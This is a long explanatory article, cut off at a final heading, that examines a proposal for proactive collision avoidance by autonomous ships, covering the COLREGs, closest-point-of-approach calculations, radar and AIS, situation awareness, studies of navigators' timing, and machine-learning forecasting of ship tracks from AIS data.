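# Proactive collision avoidance for autonomous ships using machine learning to emulate situation awareness

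## Collision rules, situation awareness and autonomous ships

Proactive collision avoidance means changing a ship's course or speed before any risk of collision exists, to prevent a dangerous encounter with another ship. Experienced navigators probably do this out of habit, and Murray and Perera (2021) proposed in *Proactive Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* that an autonomous ship could learn it from records of past traffic. Such a ship would share the sea with crewed ships and have to follow the same rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, publishes these rules, which apply to every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can reach.

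In an ordinary crossing, a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) in open water on a clear day. The officer on watch sees a second ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 7 to the north, heading west at 9 knots. Navigators call the ship under their control the own ship, and another ship they may have to avoid a target ship. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system for the COLREGs in which students fill in a short form with what the officer needs to know about the target. They enter the target's range, here just over 8 miles, and its relative bearing, the angle from the own ship's bow, here 30 degrees to starboard (the right-hand side). They also enter the bearing drift, which is how that angle is changing, and the target angle, the direction of the own ship as seen from the target, here 60 degrees off its port (left) bow.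 The last entries concern the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when the two ships will be nearest to each other.

If neither ship changes course or speed, the target will cross ahead and the two will come within one mile of each other after 32 minutes. The COLREGs determine whether that amounts to a risk of collision and, if so, which ship has to give way.

### The rules that govern a meeting

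Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* and the current printed edition, *COLREG* (2026), use the same wording. The lookout supports Rule 7, which requires the officer to use every available means to decide whether risk of collision exists, and to assume that it does if there is any doubt.

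Under Rule 7, there is risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. When two ships on straight tracks will reach the same spot at the same moment, the bearing from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks. In the crossing above, the bearing moves from 29.7 to 28.1 degrees in the first six minutes. The rule gives no figure for an appreciable change, and a cautious officer would treat the case as doubtful and therefore as risky. Under the same rule, risk may remain despite a changing bearing when the other vessel is very large, is towing something, or is already close.

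Once risk of collision exists, the COLREGs assign duties to each ship according to the geometry of the encounter. Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam (the line pointing straight out from the other ship's side). It must keep clear until it is finally past, and a later change of bearing does not make the encounter a crossing or relieve it of this duty. When two power-driven ships meet head-on or nearly so, Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. In a crossing, Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on its starboard side to keep clear, and that ship should also avoid passing ahead of the other. An officer who cannot tell whether their ship is overtaking, or whether a meeting is head-on, must assume that it is.

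So the northbound ship is the give-way ship, which must keep clear, and the westbound ship is the stand-on ship. Under Rule 16, the give-way ship must take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough to notice from another ship by eye or on radar, and the officer should avoid a succession of small changes. Where there is room, a turn alone may work best, provided it does not create a close situation with a third ship. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the officer must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

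Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship must first hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict its movement. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. It must manoeuvre when the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. In a crossing, a power-driven stand-on ship that manoeuvres before it is required to should not turn to port for a ship on its port side, because the give-way ship could turn late to starboard into the same water.

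The give-way and stand-on roles apply only when ships can see each other. In fog, when they cannot, Rule 19 applies instead. Under this rule, a ship that detects another by radar alone and finds a risk of collision developing must take avoiding action in ample time.

Under Rule 2, the rule of good seamanship, obeying the other rules does not excuse a master or owner who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Ample time, safe distance and ordinary practice are harder to program than the 22.5 degrees in Rule 13 because the rules give no figures for them. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021), a survey of 48 publications on the subject, notes that transferring the COLREGs to an algorithm is not trivial because the drafters wrote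 them for human operators and courts have interpreted them over time.

### Distance and time at the closest point

Navigators and programs usually put numbers on the risk with two quantities: the distance between the ships at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until they reach it (TCPA). Both follow from a short calculation. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the target ship's position minus the own ship's, and $\mathbf{v}$ the target's velocity minus the own ship's. If both ships keep their velocities, the separation after a time $t$ is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{v}t$, and its square is

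$$d^2(t)=\|\mathbf{p}\|^2+2t\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v})+t^2\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 .$$

This is a parabola in $t$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the minimum, and putting that time back in gives the distance:

$$\mathrm{TCPA}=-\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{DCPA}=\frac{|p_xv_y-p_yv_x|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

For the crossing above, with $x$ pointing east and $y$ north, $\mathbf{p}=(4,7)$ miles and $\mathbf{v}=(-9,0)-(0,12)=(-9,-12)$ knots. Then $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}=-120$ and $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2=225$, so TCPA is 120/225 of an hour, or 32 minutes. The numerator of the second formula and $\|\mathbf{v}\|$ are both 15, so DCPA is one nautical mile.

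Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, describe several problems with these formulas. A negative TCPA means that the ships were closest in the past, so a small DCPA alone does not indicate a coming collision; the ships may be drawing apart after a near miss. When the ships have identical velocities, the distance between them never changes and the formulas would divide by zero, so the program must handle that case separately. DCPA also omits the side on which the target will pass, which matters to an officer deciding which way to turn. When positions and speeds are uncertain, calculating separate ranges for DCPA and TCPA discards the information about which distance belongs with which time.

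The largest errors, though, come from assuming constant velocity. If the westbound ship slows from 9 knots to 7 just after the officer calculates DCPA, the DCPA drops from a mile to about 130 metres. The error grows with the time to the closest point. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) gives an example in which a program flags two ships because they would pass 226 metres apart in 101.6 minutes if both kept their course and speed. Over that time, an error of a tenth of a knot in one ship's speed shifts its predicted position by some 310 metres. The warning is therefore a reason to monitor the two ships, but not a reliable estimate of how close they will pass.

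Neither quantity appears in the text of the COLREGs. Murray and Perera describe how, in practice, navigators and programs take risk of collision to exist when both values fall below chosen thresholds, or when a target is due to enter the ship domain, a zone around the own ship. Most of the publications that Burmeister and Constapel reviewed use the closest point of approach to decide when to start collision avoidance. The thresholds therefore depend on how a designer interprets Rule 7 and can differ between designers.

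By the same arithmetic, if the northbound ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, DCPA rises from 1 mile to about 3.5 miles, and the turn is obvious to the officer on the other ship. A 5-degree turn raises DCPA to 1.4 miles. That may be enough to pass safely, but the stand-on ship's officer might well not notice the turn, so Rule 8, which applies only once risk of collision exists, discourages such a small change.

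### What radar and AIS show

The formulas need positions and velocities, and on most ships these come from two instruments.

Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the range and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing of any object that reflects well enough, whether or not its crew cooperates. A single echo doesn't show course or speed, so the officer or an automatic radar plotting aid, a computer, has to work these out from a series of echoes, and the estimate lags when the target turns. Rule 6 requires officers to allow for sea state, weather and interference, and for the possibility that radar may miss small vessels, ice or floating objects at an adequate range. Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on "scanty radar information".

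With the Automatic Identification System (AIS), each ship broadcasts its identity, type, position, course and speed by radio to all receivers in range. The officer can call another ship by name and read its course and speed without plotting them. Shore stations also store the messages, and Murray and Perera want ships to learn from these records of past traffic. However, AIS shows only ships that transmit, and many small craft have no AIS equipment. A 2026 IMO amendment to the SOLAS safety convention requires ships fitted with AIS, or its newer alternative VDES, to keep it running at all times, except where international agreements protect navigational information.

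Some AIS data is also less reliable than the rest, because position and speed come from the ship's instruments but the crew types in the destination. In IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a group of European states, the European Commission and several shipping bodies propose to revise the guidelines for using AIS on board. *MSC submission on AIS data standardisation* (2026) describes the changes, under which crews would select the destination from a pre-installed list of standard port codes and enter the arrival time and draught in fixed formats. A reliable destination would be very useful for forecasting where a ship will turn.

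Neither instrument replaces the lookout by sight and hearing that Rule 5 requires. At night, the red light on a ship's port side and the green one on its starboard side show which way it is heading, but for large ships the COLREGs require these sidelights to be visible at only 3 miles. In the crossing above, the officer could count on seeing the target's red light no earlier than 11 minutes before the closest point. Radar and AIS give far more notice, but a program cannot determine from them whether the two ships are in sight of each other, which it must know to choose between Rule 19 and the rules for crossing or overtaking. Most of the approaches in Burmeister and Constapel's survey that specified sensors relied on AIS and radar. Two referred to cameras, and very few took visibility into account.

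### Three levels of situation awareness

Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness to describe how two officers can look at the same screens and understand different things. The term goes back to military flying in the First World War. Murray and Perera start from the usual definition, which Mica Endsley gave in 1988. It defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Endsley later numbered these as levels 1, 2 and 3.

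On the bridge, Level 1 means noticing things. The officer spots the westbound ship, reads its range from the radar and its name from AIS, and checks the wind and the depth under the keel. An officer who misses the ship while busy with paperwork fails at this level, and nothing later can make up for it.

At level 2 the officer combines the observations to understand the situation. The bearing is nearly steady, the ships will pass a mile apart, and the target is to starboard, so the own ship will have to give way. A shoal to starboard also limits how far the own ship can turn.

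Level 3 is predicting what happens next. Suppose the officer knows from years of sailing this coast that westbound ships of this type usually turn south at a certain buoy to pick up a pilot. The target will reach the buoy in twenty minutes, and its turn would bring it towards the own ship. The DCPA display still shows one mile, because the formula extends the present course in a straight line. The officer expects the turn and can slow down a little now.

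The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is debatable. Murray and Perera place the assessment of collision risk at level 2 and reserve level 3 for longer forecasts that straight-line extrapolation cannot provide. But TCPA is also a prediction, and on a literal reading of Endsley's definition even a simple calculation like this could count as projection. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a ship's computer has "level 3 situation awareness" unless they also know how far ahead it predicts and whether it can anticipate a turn.

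### Autonomous ships and the programs that steer them

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. To qualify, a ship must have technology that adds to or takes over functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. Automation alone, such as an autopilot, is not enough. The autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions, matters most for collisions. The Code's definition of situational awareness closely follows Endsley's three levels and adds awareness of the condition of the ship's own systems.

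Autonomous ships vary widely in how much they leave for people to do. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes four degrees of autonomy, which the organisation used in an earlier review of its treaties. At degree one, seafarers are on board and automated processes support their decisions. At degree two, someone controls the ship from another location but seafarers remain on board, and at degree three the ship is controlled remotely with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions itself. The approaches in Burmeister and Constapel's survey aimed at the two ends of this scale, 29 at degree one and 18 at degree four. A single degree describes a real voyage poorly, because a ship might navigate itself across open sea and then hand over to a remote operations centre, a place ashore or elsewhere from which people can run some or all of its functions. The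 MASS Code therefore describes modes of operation, which can differ between functions and change during the voyage. A human master remains responsible in every mode.

An autonomous navigation system can use three kinds of program to look ahead and act: forecasting models, planners and learned policies. A forecasting model uses the westbound ship's recent track to estimate where that ship will be in, for example, half an hour. It only makes predictions, which can be checked later against where the ship actually went. A planner searches the own ship's possible manoeuvres for the one that best meets a stated objective, such as minimising delay or distance off the route, within safety limits. It can use a forecast or assume that other ships will keep their course and speed. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026)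 considers only targets whose DCPA and TCPA fall below set thresholds, rules out velocities that would lead to a collision or break the COLREGs, and solves an optimisation problem to choose among the rest. A learned policy goes directly from what the ship observes to a course or speed command. In *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated ships learn to avoid one another by trial, error and reward. Such a policy need not contain a separate forecast that anyone could inspect, so an observer has to judge from how it steers whether it anticipates other ships.

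## When to act early, and what human navigators anticipate

Murray and Perera want an autonomous ship to make the small turns that Rule 8 discourages, but earlier, before either ship has a duty to the other. Its navigation system must therefore be able to tell when those duties begin and forecast the other ship's movements well beyond that moment. They base this approach on the presumed habits of experienced navigators, so judging it depends partly on how early navigators really act and how well they foresee the movements of other ships.

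### Four stages of a collision situation

Murray and Perera build on a commentary by Cockcroft and Lameijer, *A Guide to the Collision Avoidance Rules*, which divides a developing collision into four stages. In stage 1 the ships are far apart, there is no risk of collision, and both may manoeuvre freely. Stage 2 begins when a risk arises and the ships take on their give-way and stand-on duties. In stage 3 the give-way ship has failed to act in time, and the stand-on ship may manoeuvre, though its officer should signal the intention. In stage 4 the stand-on ship must manoeuvre.

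A small alteration is suitable only in stage 1, when nobody is waiting for another ship to turn and it hardly matters whether anyone notices. In stage 2, the officer on the stand-on ship is holding course and needs to see that the give-way ship has turned.

Small changes also achieve more when an officer makes them early, because the new track has longer to diverge from the old one. In the crossing from the previous section, a ship heading north at 12 knots and another heading west at 9 are due to pass one mile apart. An hour before the closest point, the ships are 15 miles apart, and a 5-degree turn to starboard by the northbound ship widens the pass to 1.8 miles. The same turn gives 1.4 miles if the officer makes it 32 minutes ahead, and only 1.1 miles at 10 minutes. Slowing from 12 knots to 11 an hour ahead would give 1.6 miles, though the officer on the other ship would probably not notice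 the change.

*A Simple Problem of Ship Collision Avoidance*, a later article on a blog of Perera's university, UiT The Arctic University of Norway, gives a geometric reason why slight changes can be enough. Unlike the paths of two cars at a road junction, which cross at one fixed point, the tracks of two ships in open water can cross at infinitely many points. Many different small alterations by one ship will therefore prevent the close meeting, so it need not search for the best one. The article advises both ships to then keep their course and speed until they have passed the crossing point, since a further change could bring them together again.

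Murray and Perera suggest that a ship with a long forecast could also steer around an area where traffic is about to become dense, keep more room to manoeuvre, or plan its route around a future overtaking or head-on meeting. They expect this to lead to fewer large evasive turns and smoother traffic.

"Proactive collision avoidance for autonomous ships using machine learning to emulate situation awareness" describes stage 1 as the time before the COLREGs apply. This is true of the duties to give way and to stand on, but the rules on lookout, safe speed and assessing risk apply throughout a voyage, whatever the distance to the next ship. A system that alters course at 12 miles based on AIS data alone must still satisfy Rule 7, which warns against assumptions based on scanty information.

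### How much time stage 1 leaves

Murray and Perera report that, according to the commentary, stage 1 ends at a range of approximately 5 to 8 nautical miles in the open sea. Assuming an average speed of 15 knots, which they call conservative, they conclude that the duties of an encounter generally do not apply until 20 to 32 minutes before the closest point of approach. They also conclude that a ship must forecast up to 30 minutes ahead to act before then.

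This calculation uses the speed of a single ship where it needs the speed at which the two ships approach each other. For ships on a collision course at range $r$, TCPA is $r$ divided by that closing speed. If both sail at speed $v$ and their courses differ by an angle $\theta$, then

$$\mathrm{TCPA}=\frac{r}{2v\sin(\theta/2)} .$$

Two 15-knot ships crossing at right angles close at about 21 knots, and at 30 knots head-on. The assumed closing speed of 15 knots is correct if the target is stationary or if the two courses differ by 60 degrees. It also happens to match the crossing above, where ships of 12 and 9 knots close at exactly 15 knots.

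| Meeting | Closing speed | Time to closest point from 5 to 8 miles | Time to act in stage 1 with a 30-minute forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both ships at 15 knots | 30 knots | 10–16 min | 14–20 min |
| Crossing at right angles, both at 15 knots | 21 knots | 14–23 min | 7–16 min |
| Crossing at 12 and 9 knots, as above | 15 knots | 20–32 min | 0–10 min |
| Overtaking, 15 knots behind 10 knots | 5 knots | 60–96 min | none |

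The correction strengthens the case for the proposal in the first two meetings. Stage 1 ends later than Murray and Perera calculated, so a 30-minute forecast leaves useful time for a small change. In the slower crossing, there may be no such time if the 8-mile limit is used.

Overtaking is the worst case, because a 30-minute forecast would first show the close pass when the ships are 2.5 miles apart, well inside the limit. The limit itself seems to make little sense here, though, since few officers would see a risk of collision in a slower ship eight miles ahead that they will reach in an hour and a half. This suggests that neither a fixed range nor a fixed time can mark the end of stage 1 for every kind of meeting, and that a designer would do better to choose the forecast horizon according to closing speed.

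Cockcroft and Lameijer expect the range to vary considerably with the speed, size and manoeuvrability of the ships, the weather and sea, and the shape of the fairway. Murray and Perera say that the time will probably be shorter in complex waterways.

### Where stage 1 ends

Rule 7 gives no range, and its test of a steady compass bearing is least reliable at long range. An hour before the closest point in the example crossing, the bearing changes by less than half a degree in six minutes, even though the ships will pass a mile apart. At 15 miles, many ships on converging courses would look as if they might collide. Since doubt counts as risk, a literal reading of the rule would leave very little of stage 1.

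Murray and Perera avoid this result by adding the condition that, even if two tracks intersect, risk of collision does not exist until the ships are within a certain range. Their argument depends on this condition more than they acknowledge. If a system forecasts a collision in 25 minutes with enough confidence to justify changing course, it is hard to maintain that there was no risk of collision, especially since Rule 7 requires officers to use all available means to determine whether risk exists, and a long forecast is one of those means. A better forecast makes it harder to claim that the ship is still in stage 1. Only the range condition supports that claim, and it comes from a commentary and from practice. *A Simple Problem of Ship Collision Avoidance* is more careful on this point, stating only that the COLREGs may not apply at such distances.

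Two competent officers can therefore disagree about which stage they are in. How much this matters depends on the role the own ship would have in an encounter. If it would be the give-way ship, a small early turn does little harm. If the other officer already sees a risk, they will think the give-way ship has done too little so far, but it can still make a proper turn later (although Rule 8 discourages a series of small turns).

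If the own ship would be the stand-on ship, the same turn is more dangerous. The officer on the other ship may already be planning a manoeuvre that assumes the own ship will hold its course, as Rule 17 requires. A 5-degree change at 7 miles could disrupt that plan while being too small to see. Both ships might also adjust early at the same moment and cancel each other's effect.

A cautious system would therefore stop making small changes some way before the limit. It could, for instance, make them only when the target is more than 8 miles away, and require a wider margin when the own ship would have to stand on. If the system cannot determine whether risk exists, it should assume that it does and follow the encounter rules, making either a large alteration or none. This leaves fewer chances to act early and requires the system to forecast further ahead.

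### What navigators look for, and what trainees do

Sharma, Nazir and Ernstsen (2019) provide evidence on human anticipation in *Situation awareness information requirements for maritime navigation*, based on interviews with seven experienced navigators. They used a goal-directed task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and identifies the information each one requires. Three people with a captain's licence checked the first results. The study sorts the information navigators use into the three levels of situation awareness. It covers the pilotage phase, in which a ship sails through confined waters, usually with a local pilot on board.

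At level 3, the navigators wanted to know the projected position of their own ship and the projected movement of others. Murray and Perera quote one who wanted to know whether "I'm going to meet someone at some point", and take this as a sign that navigators predict further ahead than straight-line extrapolation allows. They may be right, but the remark mentions no time or distance, and an officer could learn the same thing by reading TCPA off a radar display. The interviews establish what kind of information seven people consider important near port, but not how far ahead or how accurately they can predict.

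Haffaci (2021) noted that only a few studies had identified what situation awareness requires in ship navigation, and that even fewer had proposed a reliable tool for measuring it. Haffaci also points out that a ship can take up to 30 minutes to stop completely, so pilots have to anticipate manoeuvres long in advance. People who handle ships must therefore be used to thinking half an hour ahead about their own vessel, but predicting what another vessel will do over the same time is a different skill.

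An experiment described in *Situation awareness and the decision-making process in a dynamic situation* comes closer to testing it. In a bridge simulator, trainee watch officers at a merchant marine training facility encountered another ship in an ambiguous situation that allowed several responses. Their decisions depended mainly on how they interpreted the rules and what they expected the other ship to do, and less on what they had perceived.

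The trainees fell into four profiles, which differed mainly in the distance at which they changed course, the direction of the turn, whether they expected the other ship to turn, and whether they referred to the rules. Of the trainees, 55% manoeuvred against the regulations, and 34% did so unsafely.

So beginners do anticipate, and their expectations influence what they do, but many still do the wrong thing. The experiment involved only trainees, so it cannot show whether experience corrects this. The trainees were also guessing whether an approaching ship would give way, whereas proactive collision avoidance needs a forecast of where a ship will be, before either crew has any reason to react to the other.

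### The distance at which navigators would turn

Zarzycki, Gil and colleagues (2025) surveyed working navigators online for *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*. Participants saw a radar screen with one clearly dangerous target, about 30 minutes from a near-collision. They used a slider from 0.1 to 10 nautical miles to give the distance at which they would begin an evasive manoeuvre or expect the target to turn. They answered for twelve directions around the ship, once for the open sea and once for restricted waters. All were asked to imagine the same ship, a large passenger and vehicle ferry with no defects, in good weather.

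The researchers discarded 12 of 76 responses as unusable, leaving answers from 28 officers of the watch, 16 chief officers, 12 captains and 8 sea pilots. About three-quarters of the participants were Polish. In the open sea, the average distance was about 4 miles for targets between dead ahead and 60 degrees to starboard, and 2.4 miles for a target directly astern. In restricted waters, the largest average was 2.7 miles. Opinions varied a lot. For a target dead ahead in the open sea, the typical range was 2.6 to 6.3 miles.

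In most scenarios of the researchers' later simulations, both ships sailed at 16 knots. At that speed, 4 miles is about 8 minutes before a head-on collision and 15 minutes before a collision with a ship 60 degrees to starboard. Stage 1 would already be over at 4 miles, by the 5-to-8-mile estimate. Participants could have moved the slider to 8 or 10 miles, but on average they stopped at half that. This counts against the idea that navigators habitually act early. However, the question asked about evasive manoeuvres, so participants may have thought of the action required in an encounter and not of routine early adjustments, such as slowing by a knot an hour ahead.

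More experienced navigators chose shorter distances, which Murray and Perera's account would not lead one to expect. For a target on the starboard bow in the open sea, captains and pilots set the distance at around 3 to 3.5 miles, and more junior officers at about one and a half times as much. Those with over 15 years at sea mostly chose 2 to 3 miles, whatever the direction. Perhaps the veterans foresee the other ship's movements well enough to wait, or perhaps they have grown comfortable with close passes. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, and with only 12 captains and 8 pilots, the differences are tentative.

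Zarzycki and colleagues then simulated a ship beginning its turn at the distances each group had chosen. They tested seven scenarios, with a slight turn of 20 degrees and a firm one of 40, and compared the results with a minimum passing distance of half a mile, which is at the lower end of what shipping companies and captains typically require. With the slight turn in open water, the distances chosen by officers of the watch kept the ships at least half a mile apart in five scenarios, the captains' distances in two, and the pilots' in one.

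The researchers conclude that it is hard to judge when to start turning to pass at a safe distance, and that experienced navigators have more trouble with this than less experienced ones. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on an assumption about how far a captain would turn, which the survey did not ask. With the 40-degree turn, the captains would have passed at half a mile or more in six of the seven scenarios, the same number as the officers of the watch. Captains who wait longer and turn harder may therefore be judging the passing distance well. In the remaining scenario, a ship approached from the port bow and should have given way under the crossing rule.

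### What ships do in AIS records

Navigators may act differently on watch than they say they would in a survey. In *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*, Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024) studied real manoeuvres recorded in three areas off the Norwegian coast between 2018 and 2021. They found 28,421 meetings in which two ships were due to pass within 5 kilometres of each other, and kept 782 in which the give-way ship made a recognisable evasive manoeuvre consistent with the COLREGs. These comprised 442 head-on meetings, 230 overtakings and 110 crossings.

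A manoeuvre counted as evasive only if it increased the predicted DCPA. In head-on and crossing meetings, any turn also had to be to starboard. The researchers also checked the tracks by eye and dropped doubtful cases, since a ship may turn to follow a channel or to avoid a small boat without AIS.

On average, ships began the manoeuvre 40.9 minutes before the predicted closest point in crossings, 40.0 minutes in overtakings and 27.6 minutes in head-on meetings. Where land covered at least a tenth of the surrounding area, these averages fell to 18.3, 13.8 and 14.4 minutes. The ship's own speed did not significantly affect the timing, except among vessels faster than about 20 knots.

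These times are probably weaker evidence for early action than they seem. They are much longer than the survey answers suggest, but the long averages probably come from slow meetings, and perhaps from a few very long times, more than from officers who turn at great distances. Hagen and colleagues kept only the AIS data from when the two ships were within 15 kilometres (about 8.1 nautical miles) of each other, which is almost exactly the outer limit of stage 1. A ship that manoeuvres 40.9 minutes ahead inside this radius must be closing at less than 12 knots.

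The course changes were often small. In head-on meetings, two-thirds of the turns were between 5 and 15 degrees, and 99% were below 30. About three-quarters were between 5 and 25 degrees in overtakings and between 5 and 30 degrees in crossings, where the largest was 74. Officers seldom changed speed to avoid another ship, and speed changed by more than 2 knots in only 27 of the 782 meetings.

Much of this resembles what Murray and Perera have in mind, with modest turns some time before the closest point. But all of it took place within about 8 miles, where the encounter rules may already require a turn that the other officer can easily notice. Either many of these ships were still in stage 1, or their officers accepted smaller turns than a strict reading of Rule 8 allows. The records don't show which. This matters for a learning system because a model trained on such data could learn to make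 small turns without learning the condition that makes them lawful.

The average DCPA was 597 metres in head-on meetings, 886 metres in crossings and 1,007 metres in overtakings, and it was smaller where there was more land. In the example crossing, the ships would pass one nautical mile (1,852 metres) apart. Many officers off Norway would probably have kept their course at that distance, and a system that altered course for every such forecast would be far more cautious than the people around it.

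AIS studies of this kind cannot show successful proactive avoidance. If an officer slows slightly at 20 miles and the two ships never come near each other, there is no evasive manoeuvre to find. Studies that start from dangerous situations have the same limitation. For instance, *AIS-based near-collision database generation and analysis of real collision avoidance manoeuvres* searches large amounts of AIS data for near-collisions and then examines how the ships escaped, so it can only include encounters that early action did not prevent.

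The records are more useful for describing what is normal once ships are close. *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) uses AIS data to derive distributions of how early ships manoeuvre and how close they come to each other. Its program for inferring other ships' intentions uses these distributions to recognise abnormal behaviour. An autonomous ship could also compare its own manoeuvres with them.

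### Mental models and the missing measurement

Murray and Perera explain human anticipation with mental models, a concept from psychology. They quote Rouse and Morris's 1985 definition of mental models as mechanisms that let people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. For a navigator, the system is the traffic in a given stretch of water.

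The paper's account of how such a model develops follows Holland and colleagues' 1986 work on learning in general. People who keep meeting similar situations begin to sort them into categories, which for ship traffic could be the usual routes through an area. For each category they also learn a transition function, an expectation of how that type of situation changes over time, and they refine it by comparing what they expected with what happened. With experience, the categories become narrower and the predictions more specific. The officer who expects certain westbound ships to turn at the pilot buoy is using one of these narrower categories.

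Murray and Perera's machine-learning method copies a theory of how navigators predict a ship's track. In this theory, the navigator on watch observes the first part of the track, matches it to a category and projects the rest from what ships in that category usually do. The method follows the same steps, using groups of past AIS tracks as the categories. Murray and Perera qualify nearly all their claims about human navigators with "likely" or "theorized", and they report no experiment of their own with navigators.

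The other studies support the theory only in part. The trainees in *Situation Awareness and the Decision-Making Process in a Dynamic Situation* relied heavily on expectations, and the authors recommend more training in recognising prototypical situations, which fits the idea of categories. The interviews confirm that projected movements matter to navigators. Neither study shows that navigators store traffic as routes, or that experienced navigators make better forecasts over half an hour. If experience did improve these forecasts, one might expect the most experienced navigators to agree more closely about when to act, but the pilots in the survey, who know their waters best, agreed least.

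These studies also don't provide a human result to compare with a machine's. Murray and Perera cite an average error of about 500 metres for their 30-minute forecasts, but there is no matching figure for experienced officers on the same ships. Researchers could obtain one by pausing recorded traffic and asking navigators to mark where each ship will be after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. If the theory is right, veterans should do best near junctions in waters they know, where ships turn in familiar ways. They should have almost no advantage over novices when a ship holds a straight track in the open sea, because a novice can extend the line with a ruler.

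## Forecasting other ships from past traffic

Straight-line prediction fails at junctions, where ships turn. As evidence that records of past traffic can help there, Murray and Perera cite their companion study, *An AIS-based deep learning framework for regional ship behavior prediction* (Murray and Perera, 2021). Its forecaster uses one ship's recent track to predict its most likely tracks over the next 30 minutes. To build it, they sorted a region's past tracks into groups and trained a separate forecasting model on each group.

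### Turning AIS messages into tracks

A ship under way broadcasts its position every 2 to 10 seconds, depending on its speed, as Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in the survey *Exploiting AIS Data for Intelligent Maritime Navigation*. A year of messages from one region therefore contains millions of points. Murray and Perera (2020) used about 15 million points recorded in 2017 around the Norwegian city of Tromsø for *A dual linear autoencoder approach for vessel trajectory prediction*, which describes an earlier and simpler forecaster.

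Before a model can learn from such records, someone has to sort the messages by ship, delete the impossible ones and cut the rest into tracks. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) give detailed rules for this in *EnvShip*, a benchmark built from public AIS records of Danish, American, Greek and Norwegian waters. They delete any report of a cargo ship moving faster than 35 knots or a tug faster than 20. They end a track when the ship has sent no message for more than ten minutes, and they fill in missing positions only across gaps of up to two minutes. The cleaned tracks have one position every 20 seconds.

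*Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment*, the study behind the 101-minute collision warning in the first section, is less strict. It splits a track only after an hour without a position report, then draws a smooth curve through the remaining points. A ship at 12 knots can sail almost 12 nautical miles in such a gap, and the model would then train on the curve as if the ship had followed it.

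To use these models at sea, a ship must also receive enough of the target's track. According to Tu and colleagues, a ship's AIS receiver typically covers 15 to 20 nautical miles. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each will close 15 miles in half an hour, so the first signals arrive barely in time for a 30-minute forecast. If the model also needs 30 minutes of past track, as in the longer of the two forecasting tasks in *EnvShip*, a target first detected at 20 miles will be only 5 miles away when the forecast can begin. The ship would need positions relayed from shore stations or satellites, or a model that can work from a few minutes of track.

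### Grouping similar tracks

Tracks are hard to compare because they contain different numbers of points. Murray and Perera first use a neural network called a variational recurrent autoencoder to compress each track into a code, a short, fixed-length list of numbers. The network is recurrent because it processes the track one point at a time and updates an internal summary after each. Its first half, the encoder, turns the final summary into the code. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs the track from the code alone. Because the code is so short, the reconstruction can only be accurate if the code captures the main differences between tracks, such as where a ship turned and how fast it was going.

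"Variational" means that the encoder gives a mean and a spread for the code, and the decoder works from a random draw. For a track $\mathbf{x}$ with code $\mathbf{z}$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=-\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{x})}\big[\log p(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{z})\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{x})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is large when the redrawn track differs from the original. The second grows as the distribution of codes for a track, $q(\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{x})$, departs from a standard normal distribution. This penalty keeps the codes close together, so tracks with neighbouring codes tend to look alike. Training does not require hand-labelled tracks.

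The HDBSCAN algorithm then looks for groups of codes that lie close together. For each code, it measures the distance to the code's $k$-th nearest neighbour, which shows how crowded its surroundings are. It links all the codes into a tree in which links through sparse areas count as long, then cuts the links one by one, starting with the longest. This splits the tree into smaller and smaller groups, and the algorithm keeps those that persist over a wide range of cuts. There is no training loss to minimise, and the user doesn't need to choose the number of groups in advance. Codes in sparse areas end up in no group, and HDBSCAN labels them as noise.

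A group might contain the ferries on one crossing, or cargo ships that pass through a sound and then turn north. The grouping is based only on how ships moved, so it may split one route into several groups if some ships keep to one side of the lane or slow down earlier.

### Matching a new ship to a group

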